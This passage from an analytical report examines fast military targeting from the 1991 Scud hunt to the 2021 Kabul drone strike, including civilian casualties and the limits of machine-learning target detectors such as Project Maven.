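| Find | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fix | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Target | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Engage | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 |

The software saves 6.5 minutes, and the two procedural changes save 12. Neither is enough by itself, and the procedural changes alone would still leave a total of 24 minutes. With both, the attack falls inside the window with 2.5 minutes to spare.

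Once tasks overlap, a faster tool may save no time. Software that did the deconfliction in 1 minute instead of 5 would have saved 4 minutes in the original sequence. In the parallel version it saves nothing, because approval still has to wait 7 minutes for the estimate and the legal check. Cutting a minute from the estimate would shorten the whole engagement by a minute. The checks therefore remain under time pressure, mainly the estimate, the legal check and the approval, which now take up 10 of the 17.5 minutes.

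Overlapping the tasks has drawbacks too. The aircraft leaves its planned mission before anyone has validated the target, so if the target is then rejected, the force has disrupted that mission for nothing. There is also little slack. If cloud breaks the track and the staff have to repeat the 4-minute fix before continuing the checks, the total rises to 21.5 minutes and they miss the launcher.

The staff in the example wouldn't know that the halt will last 20 minutes, either. If they expect it to last 15 minutes, a 17.5-minute process will look too slow, and they may cut 2.5 minutes from the checks even though they have enough time.

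## Results of faster strikes by Western forces, 1991 to 2021

### The hunt for Scud launchers in 1991

After firing a Scud missile in the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi crew could drive its launcher five miles in ten minutes. An aircraft that arrived then might have to search 78 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. This is the area of a circle with a five-mile radius. The area grows with the square of the delay, so at the same speed the launcher could be anywhere within about 20 square miles after five minutes and about 314 after twenty.

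Aircraft from the American-led coalition flew 2,493 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, most of them in the first three weeks of the air war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Crews reported striking 100 mobile launchers. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to a sensor. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats that conclusion and calls the hunt's effectiveness questionable. United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed even one mobile launcher.

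The true number may still be above zero, since the survey's researchers had no access to Iraqi records. American and British commandos, who marked targets for aircraft with lasers, also reported some success. One team found nine launchers under a bridge on the road from Baghdad to Amman. Another discovered preparations for a salvo of up to 29 missiles, and the coalition then destroyed the site. Both accounts come from an article by an American general, E. M. Flanagan, whereas the inspectors looked for physical evidence.

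SOF News' *Desert Storm* describes how Iraqi crews camouflaged their launchers, often moved them at night and left the launch site quickly. The launchers gave off no radio or radar signal distinct enough to reveal their location, and decoy vehicles drew aircraft away. A faster response would have helped only during the short time a launcher was exposed after firing. It would not have helped aircrews find a launcher hidden under a bridge or tell a decoy from a real one. Because of the false reports of success, commanders also had a poor idea of how many launchers were left.

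Missing the launchers had deadly consequences. Iraq fired 40 missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to the Department of Defense (1996). On 25 February, one hit a barracks in Dhahran, killing 28 American military personnel and injuring 100. The Department credits the hunt with cutting launches from an average of five a day in the first ten days to about one a day in the remaining 33. That is plausible, because a crew that spends the night hiding has less time to fire, so the hunt may have saved lives without destroying any launchers. But Iraq may also have fired less for other reasons, such as saving missiles, and the averages can't separate these causes.

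### Kosovo and Afghanistan

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, American Predator drones sent video to headquarters but carried no weapons, so another aircraft had to find the target again and attack it. Roughly a third of the bombs in that campaign were precision-guided, compared with 8 per cent in 1991. Pilots could hit their targets more often, but they didn't always know what they were aiming at. In *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of *Off Target* (2003), the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch refers to seven attacks on civilian convoys and says American crews bombed many convoys after mistaking them for military ones. It also credits NATO with applying lessons from one such attack before the campaign ended.

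From 2001, some Predator drones in Afghanistan carried Hellfire missiles, so the crew that found a target could attack it without handing it over to anyone else, and could watch it until the missile struck. The American military also introduced a formal process there for time-sensitive targets, which combined accurate weapons with near-real-time intelligence.

U.S. Joint Forces Command drew on Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan for the advice on authority to strike in its 2002 handbook. It told joint force commanders that their advance guidance on time-sensitive targets might be among the most critical decisions of an operation. An Air Force study of the Afghan campaign, completed in August 2003, found no single authoritative doctrine for time-sensitive targeting and no mechanism for measuring how well it worked. The study recommended that the service examine how far technology was driving doctrine.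 By then, American forces had used time-sensitive targeting on a larger scale in Iraq.

Early strikes against leaders had poor results. Human Rights Watch reports that, excluding attacks by armed Predators, air strikes aimed at leaders in Yugoslavia and Afghanistan apparently killed none of their intended targets. After a strike on a building in November 2001, Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke called it a good target because several strands of intelligence indicated that senior leaders were inside, but she admitted that the military had no names.

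### The targeting cell in Iraq, 2003

The coalition directed the air war over Iraq from an operations centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the centre had 672 staff before the war and 1,966 on 21 March, the second day of the invasion. Only about 43 per cent had formal training in running such a centre. The Air Force gives no separate staffing or training figures for the cell that handled time-sensitive targets.

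The air commander and the head of Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, limited time-sensitive targets to leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. The cell could also use its tools against other mobile or important targets, which the Air Force counted separately as dynamic targets. For these it diverted aircraft already in the air. The cell had a large supply of intelligence to draw on. Over the 30 days covered by the Air Force's figures, coalition aircraft collected about 3,200 hours of video and 42,000 images, and four Predator drones flew in combat simultaneously for the first time.

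Lawyers still reviewed urgent strikes, but much faster than planned ones. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then vice director for operations on the Joint Staff, told reporters that urgent targets had to fit criteria worked out in advance. Software helped staff estimate collateral damage quickly. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally approve any target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties.

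The Air Force counted the following missions:

| Type of mission | South | West | North | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive: leaders | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Time-sensitive: weapons of mass destruction | 66 | 19 | 17 | 102 |
| Time-sensitive: terrorists | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All time-sensitive | 108 | 21 | 27 | 156 |
| Dynamic | 243 | 271 | 172 | 686 |

These 842 missions were a small part of the air war, in which the coalition struck nearly 19,900 aim points, mostly in support of ground troops. Air Force Magazine (2003) reported the totals as numbers of targets, but the Air Force had counted missions. The Air Force did not publish how many missions succeeded, and it called its figures an initial listing of facts rather than an analysis.

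Almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive missions were against suspected weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq. Some of those missions may have been against missile launchers or other delivery systems. Even so, many of the time-sensitive targets were probably not what staff believed they were.

### Strikes on Iraqi leaders

None of the 50 strikes on leaders killed the person it was meant for. Human Rights Watch spent a month in Iraq and studied four of the strikes in detail. Those four strikes killed 42 civilians.

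| Date in 2003 | Place | Intended target | Main intelligence | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | A human source | 1 |
| 5 April | al-Tuwaisi, Basra | General Ali Hassan al-Majid | Reportedly a human source | 17 |
| 7 April | al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein and perhaps his sons | Reportedly a satellite phone, backed by a human source | 18 |
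| 7 or 8 April | al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam Hussein's half-brother | Probably a satellite phone | 6 |

American intelligence located several leaders through the satellite navigation chips in their Thuraya satellite phones. The chips were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to the manufacturer. The bombs that fell on al-Mansur had a published accuracy of 13 metres, meaning that about half should land within that distance of the aim point. The caller could therefore be anywhere in an area nearly 60 times as large as the circle in which half the bombs should land. The phone also needed a clear view of the sky, so the caller was probably outdoors, while the bombs were meant for buildings.

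A phone's position also doesn't show who is holding it. Iraqi leaders probably knew the Americans could trace the phones and may have used them to deceive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon said it had other intelligence to back up the signals. But in three of the four strikes, a human source had reportedly placed the leader at the site, and all three reports were wrong.

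The al-Mansur strike was the fastest of the four with published timings. Four 2,000-pound bombs hit the building 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein might have entered it. The bomber's flight took about 12 of those minutes, leaving about 33 to interpret the report, prepare the attack and get a decision. McChrystal presented the 45 minutes as an achievement, but a Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the lack of time had led to an inadequate estimate of civilian harm.

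A fuller estimate might have led the staff to choose a smaller weapon or call off the strike. It could not have shown that Saddam Hussein was somewhere else, because that mistake was made in the fix step. With more time, analysts could perhaps have checked the source's story, but if he had been there at all, he could have left in the meantime.

Haste explains the deaths in Basra less well. Human Rights Watch infers from the crater that the aircraft used a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, the smallest guided bomb available at the time, on a crowded street. It thinks the military probably accepted a high level of expected harm because it valued the target so highly. The bomb destroyed the families' houses on either side of the targeted building, after a first bomb had missed and landed in the road.

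The failures didn't lead commanders to stop the strikes. British officials at first reported that al-Majid had died in Basra, and Vice President Dick Cheney said in May that he thought the al-Mansur strike had killed Saddam Hussein. A senior Central Command official called damage assessment "broken" because it couldn't keep up with the fighting. The coalition flew all 50 missions without a reliable way to learn that the method wasn't working. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis were dead or in custody, all as a result of events after major combat ended.

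There was a serious military argument for trying to kill leaders, since a leader who escapes can go on ordering attacks and his death might shorten a war by weeks. Human Rights Watch did not assess the advantage of killing particular leaders. But all 50 attempts failed, so any benefit came only from disrupting the leaders' movements, and nobody has quantified that benefit.

In the same investigation, the researchers found no civilian casualties directly linked to air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field, except where cluster bombs were involved. They knew of only one report of aircraft hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, a bus on a bridge, where Syria said five people died. Strikes on troops and vehicles could also come at short notice, but crews could usually see what they were attacking, often away from towns. The leadership strikes combined speed with unseen targets in crowded neighbourhoods,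 so the civilian casualties can't be blamed on speed alone. Nor can the average casualties for all 50 strikes be estimated from the four cases, because the researchers studied places where civilians had been killed or hurt.

### Planned and rapid-response strikes in Afghanistan

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) provides the best-known comparison of planned and unplanned air strikes. "Contact" here means an unexpected fight between ground troops and the enemy. The troops often call for aircraft, which may attack within minutes. U.S. Joint Forces Command included such situations in its 2002 list of time-sensitive targets.

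The researchers compiled a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. They took data on civilian deaths from the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid organisations, hospitals and the press. For 2008 they relied mainly on the security office and the press.

| Period | Air strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Planned strikes that killed civilians |
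|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1, doubtful |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1, doubtful |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | at least 119 | 0 |

In total, 556 people died in 47 strikes. AIN, an aviation news service, reported in *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008) that NATO and Central Command disputed the figures. It also reported that planned missions had caused no casualties, a stronger claim than Human Rights Watch made.

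Both cases counted as planned strikes are uncertain. Seven civilians died in June 2007 in an attack on a religious school in Paktika province, but military sources suggested that the school was hit by rockets fired from the ground rather than by an air strike. Four died in a house in December 2006, in an air strike that may not have been planned. Even if both cases are counted, planned strikes account for 11 of the 556 deaths, or 2 per cent.

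Planned strikes are likely to be safer because they go through more checks. NATO's military lawyers told Human Rights Watch that before a planned strike, staff studied the pattern of life for hours or days and made a formal damage estimate. They said the pilot also had to identify the target by sight and could call off the attack. When troops were under fire, a quick estimate by the controller on the ground was often one of the only checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Airpower Kills Civilians* accepted the finding and attributed the problem to cases with no time for careful planning.

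Human Rights Watch does not report how many planned strikes there were, so nobody can calculate from its figures what share of them killed civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aircraft made 1,000 strikes, and that 2 planned strikes and 45 others killed civilians. If 40 of the 1,000 were planned, the rates would be 5 per cent for planned strikes and 4.7 per cent for the rest, and planning would have made no visible difference. If 500 were planned, the rates would be 0.4 per cent and 9 per cent.

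Even with the missing number, the comparison would not show the effect of speed alone. Planners can choose a time and place with few civilians, while ambushed troops must fight where they are attacked, often in a village. In several cases Taliban fighters had prevented families from leaving. Many of the deaths followed calls for help from small special forces teams that had few heavy weapons. American troops could also call in a defensive strike against a threat of imminent force, whereas NATO's rules required "manifest and overwhelming force".

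Some unplanned strikes were not especially fast. On 4 March 2007, two men fired a rocket at an American outpost in Kapisa province, and American pilots saw armed men enter a compound. American troops fired mortars for an hour before an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house. Nine civilians died. A relative said that American soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen women and children there. If so, there was an hour in which to pass that information on. The battle in Chora district in June 2007 lasted for days, with air strikes throughout. "Unplanned" in this study therefore includes strikes that lacked preparation as well as strikes that lacked time.

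In July 2007, after protests from President Hamid Karzai, NATO and the United States said they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks that might harm civilians. Air strikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of that year, far fewer than earlier in the year, even though the tonnage of bombs increased. Delaying attacks may have reduced the deaths, but the fighting had also moved to thinly populated mountains, and deaths rose again in 2008.

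Delaying strikes can also harm troops in these battles. American and British planners said that troops were usually told to withdraw without air strikes, and that most strikes came when an ambush had cut off their retreat. A slow strike may be of little use to those soldiers. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that extra precautions can put troops at greater risk, at least in the immediate situation. It still recommends a proper damage estimate and a trained controller for every such strike.

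### The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation from Kabul airport, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. American forces expected another attack, and in the 36 hours before their own strike they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory. A white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, came up repeatedly.

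On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K, according to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He said a white Corolla arrived at 8:52, two men got out and received a bag from a third, and the drones followed the car when it left.

The car picked up another man with a bag and at 9:35 reached a building housing the office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, new intelligence indicated that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. That afternoon the men loaded the car again, and analysts judged the cargo to be explosives. They based this judgement on the size of a package and how carefully the driver had loaded it, according to investigation records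 cited in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*.

After dropping off his passengers, the driver backed into a courtyard at 4:51, about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had been all day. The strike cell, which was in Qatar according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, treated the car as an imminent threat and attacked it in self-defence. It chose this moment because the car was standing still, which should have reduced the danger to bystanders. The Hellfire missile, which the cell had set to explode inside the vehicle, hit at 4:53.

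A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other people, seven of them children. The children were aged two to 16, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The strike cell had reported only two adults at the scene. It also took a large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car, but investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited.

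Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for his review of the strike, including 22 who had taken part in it directly. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). The Pentagon released a fact sheet but kept the report classified, so outsiders can't check how he weighed the evidence.

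McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", since the cell had followed the car for about eight hours. In the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure" and of having no time to study the pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because the drones had watched the car all day but the strike came two minutes after it parked in the courtyard, which left hardly any time to find out who lived there. Evidence of a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said noted that he had weeks to examine the same data that the strike team had to digest in hours.

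Eight hours of video did not correct the mistake about the driver either. It gave analysts many observations but few independent tests of their original idea. Carrying a bag and some jugs and loading the car carefully could all be part of an ordinary working day. Analysts who already suspected the driver could count each as further support, although none would have meant much without the first visit to the suspected compound.

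Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from a "very unique" case in a compressed period of high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued instead that his own account raised profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. One strike can't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that watching a target by drone for a long time doesn't guarantee civilians' safety.

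The threat to the airport was real. McKenzie also credited an earlier strike, in Nangarhar province, with killing an attack planner and disrupting some of ISIS-K's plans. But sensors were limited, and on 29 August the Americans followed no one else as closely as Ahmadi. The next day, rockets were fired at the airport from near the first compound, which the analysts had correctly linked to ISIS-K.

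## Machine learning for finding and identifying targets

Drones and satellites record far more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022, an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. An image detector scans the images first and marks objects for an analyst to look at. It helps most in the find step. In the fix step, it can also suggest what an object is, but this is harder and mistakes are more dangerous.

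### How an image detector works

Engineers train a detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it with a class such as "tank" or "person". They then test the detector on labelled images that they kept out of training. If the test images come from the same cameras and places as the training images, a good result shows only that the detector works under those conditions.

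On a new image, the trained model produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, and the software shows the analyst only the boxes that score above it. Suppose a model trained to detect launchers gives a real launcher 0.91, a fuel lorry 0.64 and a shed 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees the launcher and the lorry. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the lorry but would also remove a half-hidden launcher that scored 0.7.

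Three measures describe these mistakes:

- Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are launchers.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other objects that the detector wrongly flags.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that the detector flags 1 per cent of the harmless vehicles. If harmless vehicles far outnumber targets, much more than 1 per cent of the alerts may be wrong.

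### When launchers are rare

In an invented example, a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. A detector with 90 per cent recall flags 18 launchers and misses 2. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 other vehicles, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts are right. The table compares this with three other cases, all with 90 per cent recall.

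| Case | Vehicles | Launchers | False-positive rate | Launchers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 18 | about 100 | about 15% |
| Whole region, better detector | 10,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 18 | about 10 | about 64% |
| Known hiding area | 200 | 20 | 1% | 18 | about 2 | about 91% |
| Test set, half launchers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 10 | about 99% |

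The first, third and fourth rows describe the same detector. Its precision changes because launchers make up a different share of the vehicles in each. A supplier could truthfully report 99 per cent precision from the test set, but most alerts would still be false for a unit searching the whole region. Good intelligence about where to look can improve precision as much as a better model can.

Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, is even less informative here. It is about 99 per cent in the first row, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.8 per cent and find no launchers.

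A detector with 15 per cent precision may still be useful for searching. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to check a vehicle, checking all 10,000 would take 83 hours, while checking the 118 alerts takes 59 minutes. That is still too slow for a launcher that halts for 20 minutes. The better detector produces only 28 alerts, which take 14 minutes to check. In both cases somebody has to check the alerts, because an alert from the first detector is much more likely to be an ordinary vehicle than a launcher.

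### Project Maven

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded the American military's best-known detection programme on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first job was to help analysts with video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State. Work told it to organise data labelling, supply algorithms to detect and classify objects and alert analysts, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day stages.

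Work had already seen a demonstration, which Kraus (2026) describes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, had paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

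Building a working system from there took a lot of manual labour. Technology companies had huge collections of labelled images of cats and traffic lights, but nobody had the equivalent for tanks or weapons factories. Thousands of people labelled images by hand, according to Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), which is based on Manson's reporting. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, says a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

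The team put its first algorithms into use at the end of 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) places the trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, where the software marked people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone. Manson's book places the first deployment in Somalia. The accounts may describe two different trials, or the location given at the time may have been wrong.

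Project Maven's software annoyed its users in Somalia. It assessed each frame of video separately, so a marker flickered whenever the model detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also flagged far too much, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The operators disconnected it. Maven then sent someone with experience of drone video, who worked alongside them and helped tune the display. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

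Google, an early supplier, did not renew its Maven contract after employees protested in 2018, but other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, supplied models. In 2020 Maven began training models on satellite photographs. Its detectors now also search radar and infrared images for objects such as tanks, missile launchers and warships. Users see the results as boxes on a map or video in the Maven Smart System, the wider platform that combines these detections with other intelligence.

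### Published accuracy figures

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Military Times cited Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, according to which Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate reportedly fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

In the Bloomberg podcast of 28 February 2024, the 60 and 84 per cent refer to identifying a tank rather than objects in general, and the people are from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that has experimented with Maven since 2020. The 60 per cent was therefore at least two years old when Military Times cited it in the present tense. The lowest figure comes from experts who told Manson that the rate could drop to 30 per cent with snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type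 of object.

Bloomberg gives no test date, number of images or false-positive rate. "Correctly identify" could mean the share of tanks that the software found (recall) or the share of its labels that were right.

The 60 per cent in Government Executive's 2017 article is a different result. The published figures for Maven's detectors are as follows:

| When | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
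| December 2017 | People, cars and buildings in ScanEagle video | About 60% right after a few days, about 80% after just over a week | Government Executive |
| From late 2017 | Drone video in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| By February 2024 | Tanks, 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%; people 84% | Bloomberg |
| Undated | Models that worked in Afghanistan, then used in the Philippines | 70%, falling to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |

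These results don't form a trend, because the objects and places differ, and the measures probably do too. The improvement in 2017 came after analysts corrected the software's mistakes and engineers updated it on site, so some of the improvement may have been adaptation to one location. Three of the four rows also rely on one reporter, Manson. She interviewed hundreds of people and reports failures as well as successes, but outsiders can't check her figures against test records.

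More recent evidence is less precise. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven Smart System had improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gave no detection rate. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the algorithms improved during American support for Ukraine, and that she had been told they helped the Americans find Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case the Americans told the Ukrainians about a target they had identified as a launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. That is impressively fast for a kind of target that coalition aircraft failed to find in 1991. But one success doesn't show how many launchers the software missed or how many lorries it mistook for launchers.

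The Pentagon has test results for Project Maven's algorithms. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the Maven team regularly inspected how its algorithms performed, but that its metrics for monitoring contractors were provisional and not formally documented. The inspector general's 2019 evaluation of Maven itself is classified.

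### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

An experimental Air Force program, separate from Maven, provides a public example of a detector failing outside its training conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When the testers switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores were still about 90 per cent.

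People have sometimes mistaken that 90 per cent for the program's earlier accuracy, which Simpson did not give. Military Times describes the 25 per cent as performance in "real conditions", but Simpson mentioned only changes to the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles. Because all three changed together, the test doesn't show which one lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue the work.

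More varied training data would help, but it is hard to get. A car company can film pedestrians from every side, while an air force has few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles, and those are mostly taken from above. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones. These can add new angles and backgrounds, but someone has to anticipate the conditions in which the model will be used.

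New terrain is a common cause of failure. In 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, cited more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that hadn't appeared in the training video as examples, IBTimes UK reported. He wanted to spend the first five days of a deployment refining the algorithm. If a launcher appeared on the first day of a war, that work would not be finished. In the Philippines, Maven's models had to find people against thick green jungle after working in Afghanistan, where the ground was dusty and yellow.

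Weather and damage can also make familiar objects look different. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or to tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The models also had trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets. At sea, spray on a camera lens sometimes interrupted ship tracking.

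Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are hidden. He considers it more useful in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate for software on drones, so it can't be compared directly with Maven's figures.

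Decoys lower precision. A model trained to recognize launchers may mistake decoys for real ones, as coalition crews did in 1991, but across a whole region within minutes. Engineers can add pictures of decoys to the training set, but this helps only with types they already know. Combining cameras with infrared and radar should make deception harder, because a convincing decoy would then need the right heat and radar reflection as well as the right shape.

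Even a perfect detector may not prevent a mistaken strike if the reference data is old. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the rest of the site. CNN's sources said that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A detector that labelled the site "building" would have been correct, but the label would not have shown that the building was a school.

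Former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say human analysts missed the changes. Software that compares old and new satellite images might have flagged the wall and the separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone requested such a check. The case therefore supports using image software to re-examine old targets, and it also supports the warning that fast systems can spread old mistakes.

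### Why a label is not positive identification

Positive identification covers a target's function as well as its location. A specific label can be strong evidence of function. An object correctly labelled "battle tank" almost certainly belongs to an armed force, although it may be a wreck. The labels "truck", "person" and "building" are much weaker evidence, because most objects in these classes are civilian.

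Detailed labels are also harder to produce. An early Maven project had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found it too difficult to separate subclasses and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Manson told Democracy Now! that experienced screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, while these algorithms could not. The relevant detail sometimes covered as few as three pixels. She stressed that this early case does not represent current software.

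Even the shape of the marker affected identification. The Maven team had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, and the blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder from the analyst.

Analysts may learn little from correct labels about the people they are watching, as the Kabul strike shows. A detector could have correctly labelled the white Corolla as a car and Zemari Ahmadi and his colleagues as people, but the analysts would not have learned from those labels that the men worked for an aid organisation.

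A confidence score doesn't close this gap. At best, the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.95 for "launcher" are launchers. The Air Force program was badly calibrated in its new conditions. A model can also lose its calibration just because launchers are rarer in the field than in the test set, as in the invented example above.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that an object belongs to a class. It doesn't show how the object is being used or whether an attack would meet the rules on proportionality and precautions. A school bus, for example, might score 0.99 as a "vehicle". Raising the threshold doesn't provide this missing information, because it only selects objects that look more like the training examples.

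### Comparing software with human analysts

Maven's supporters reply that people make these mistakes too, and good evidence supports this. Manson describes teams of five who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. If the 84 per cent figure for the 18th Airborne Corps measures recall, its people overlooked about one tank in six. In Minab, people apparently overlooked a school, even though the school had its own website.

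One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul would be alive if the introduction of AI on drone video had not been delayed, according to Kraus. That is possible, since evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the missile hit. But the software would have had to detect a small figure in a courtyard, and someone would have had to notice the alert and stop the strike within those two minutes. The software probably wouldn't have corrected the mistake about Ahmadi, which the analysts had made hours earlier. Nobody has published a test of a detector on the Kabul video.

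The stronger argument for detectors is that they can cover more material. The official responsible for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over most of the programme in 2023, told Bloomberg that scale was a bigger advantage than speed. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly across a set of images, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images. With 84 per cent recall, they find about 8 tanks. Software with 60 per cent recall that searches every image finds 60, along with an unknown number of false alarms. The analysts do better when there is only one image and plenty of time.

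The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expect users to compare an AI system's performance with how well the work went before they had it. A fair test would give the same images and time limit to analysts alone, the software alone, and analysts using the software. The images would need to include bad weather, decoys and places absent from the training data, with targets about as rare as they are in the field. Testers would report misses and false alarms separately, and count any target in footage that nobody had time to watch as a miss. They would also record how often each group mistook civilians for fighters.

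The results for analysts using the software matter most, because armed forces say they will work this way, and these results can't be worked out from how people and software perform separately. For example, the published figures of 84 per cent for people and 60 per cent for software can be treated as recall on the same tanks. If people and software make mistakes independently, both miss only about 6 per cent of the tanks, so together they could find 94 per cent. If the software finds only tanks that people would have spotted anyway, the total stays at 84 per cent. It could even fall towards 60 per cent if analysts stop searching outside the boxes the software draws.

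## Machine learning for choosing how to attack

After staff identify and locate a target, they choose a force to attack it. They do this during the target step, alongside the checks before approval. A decision aid can recommend options.

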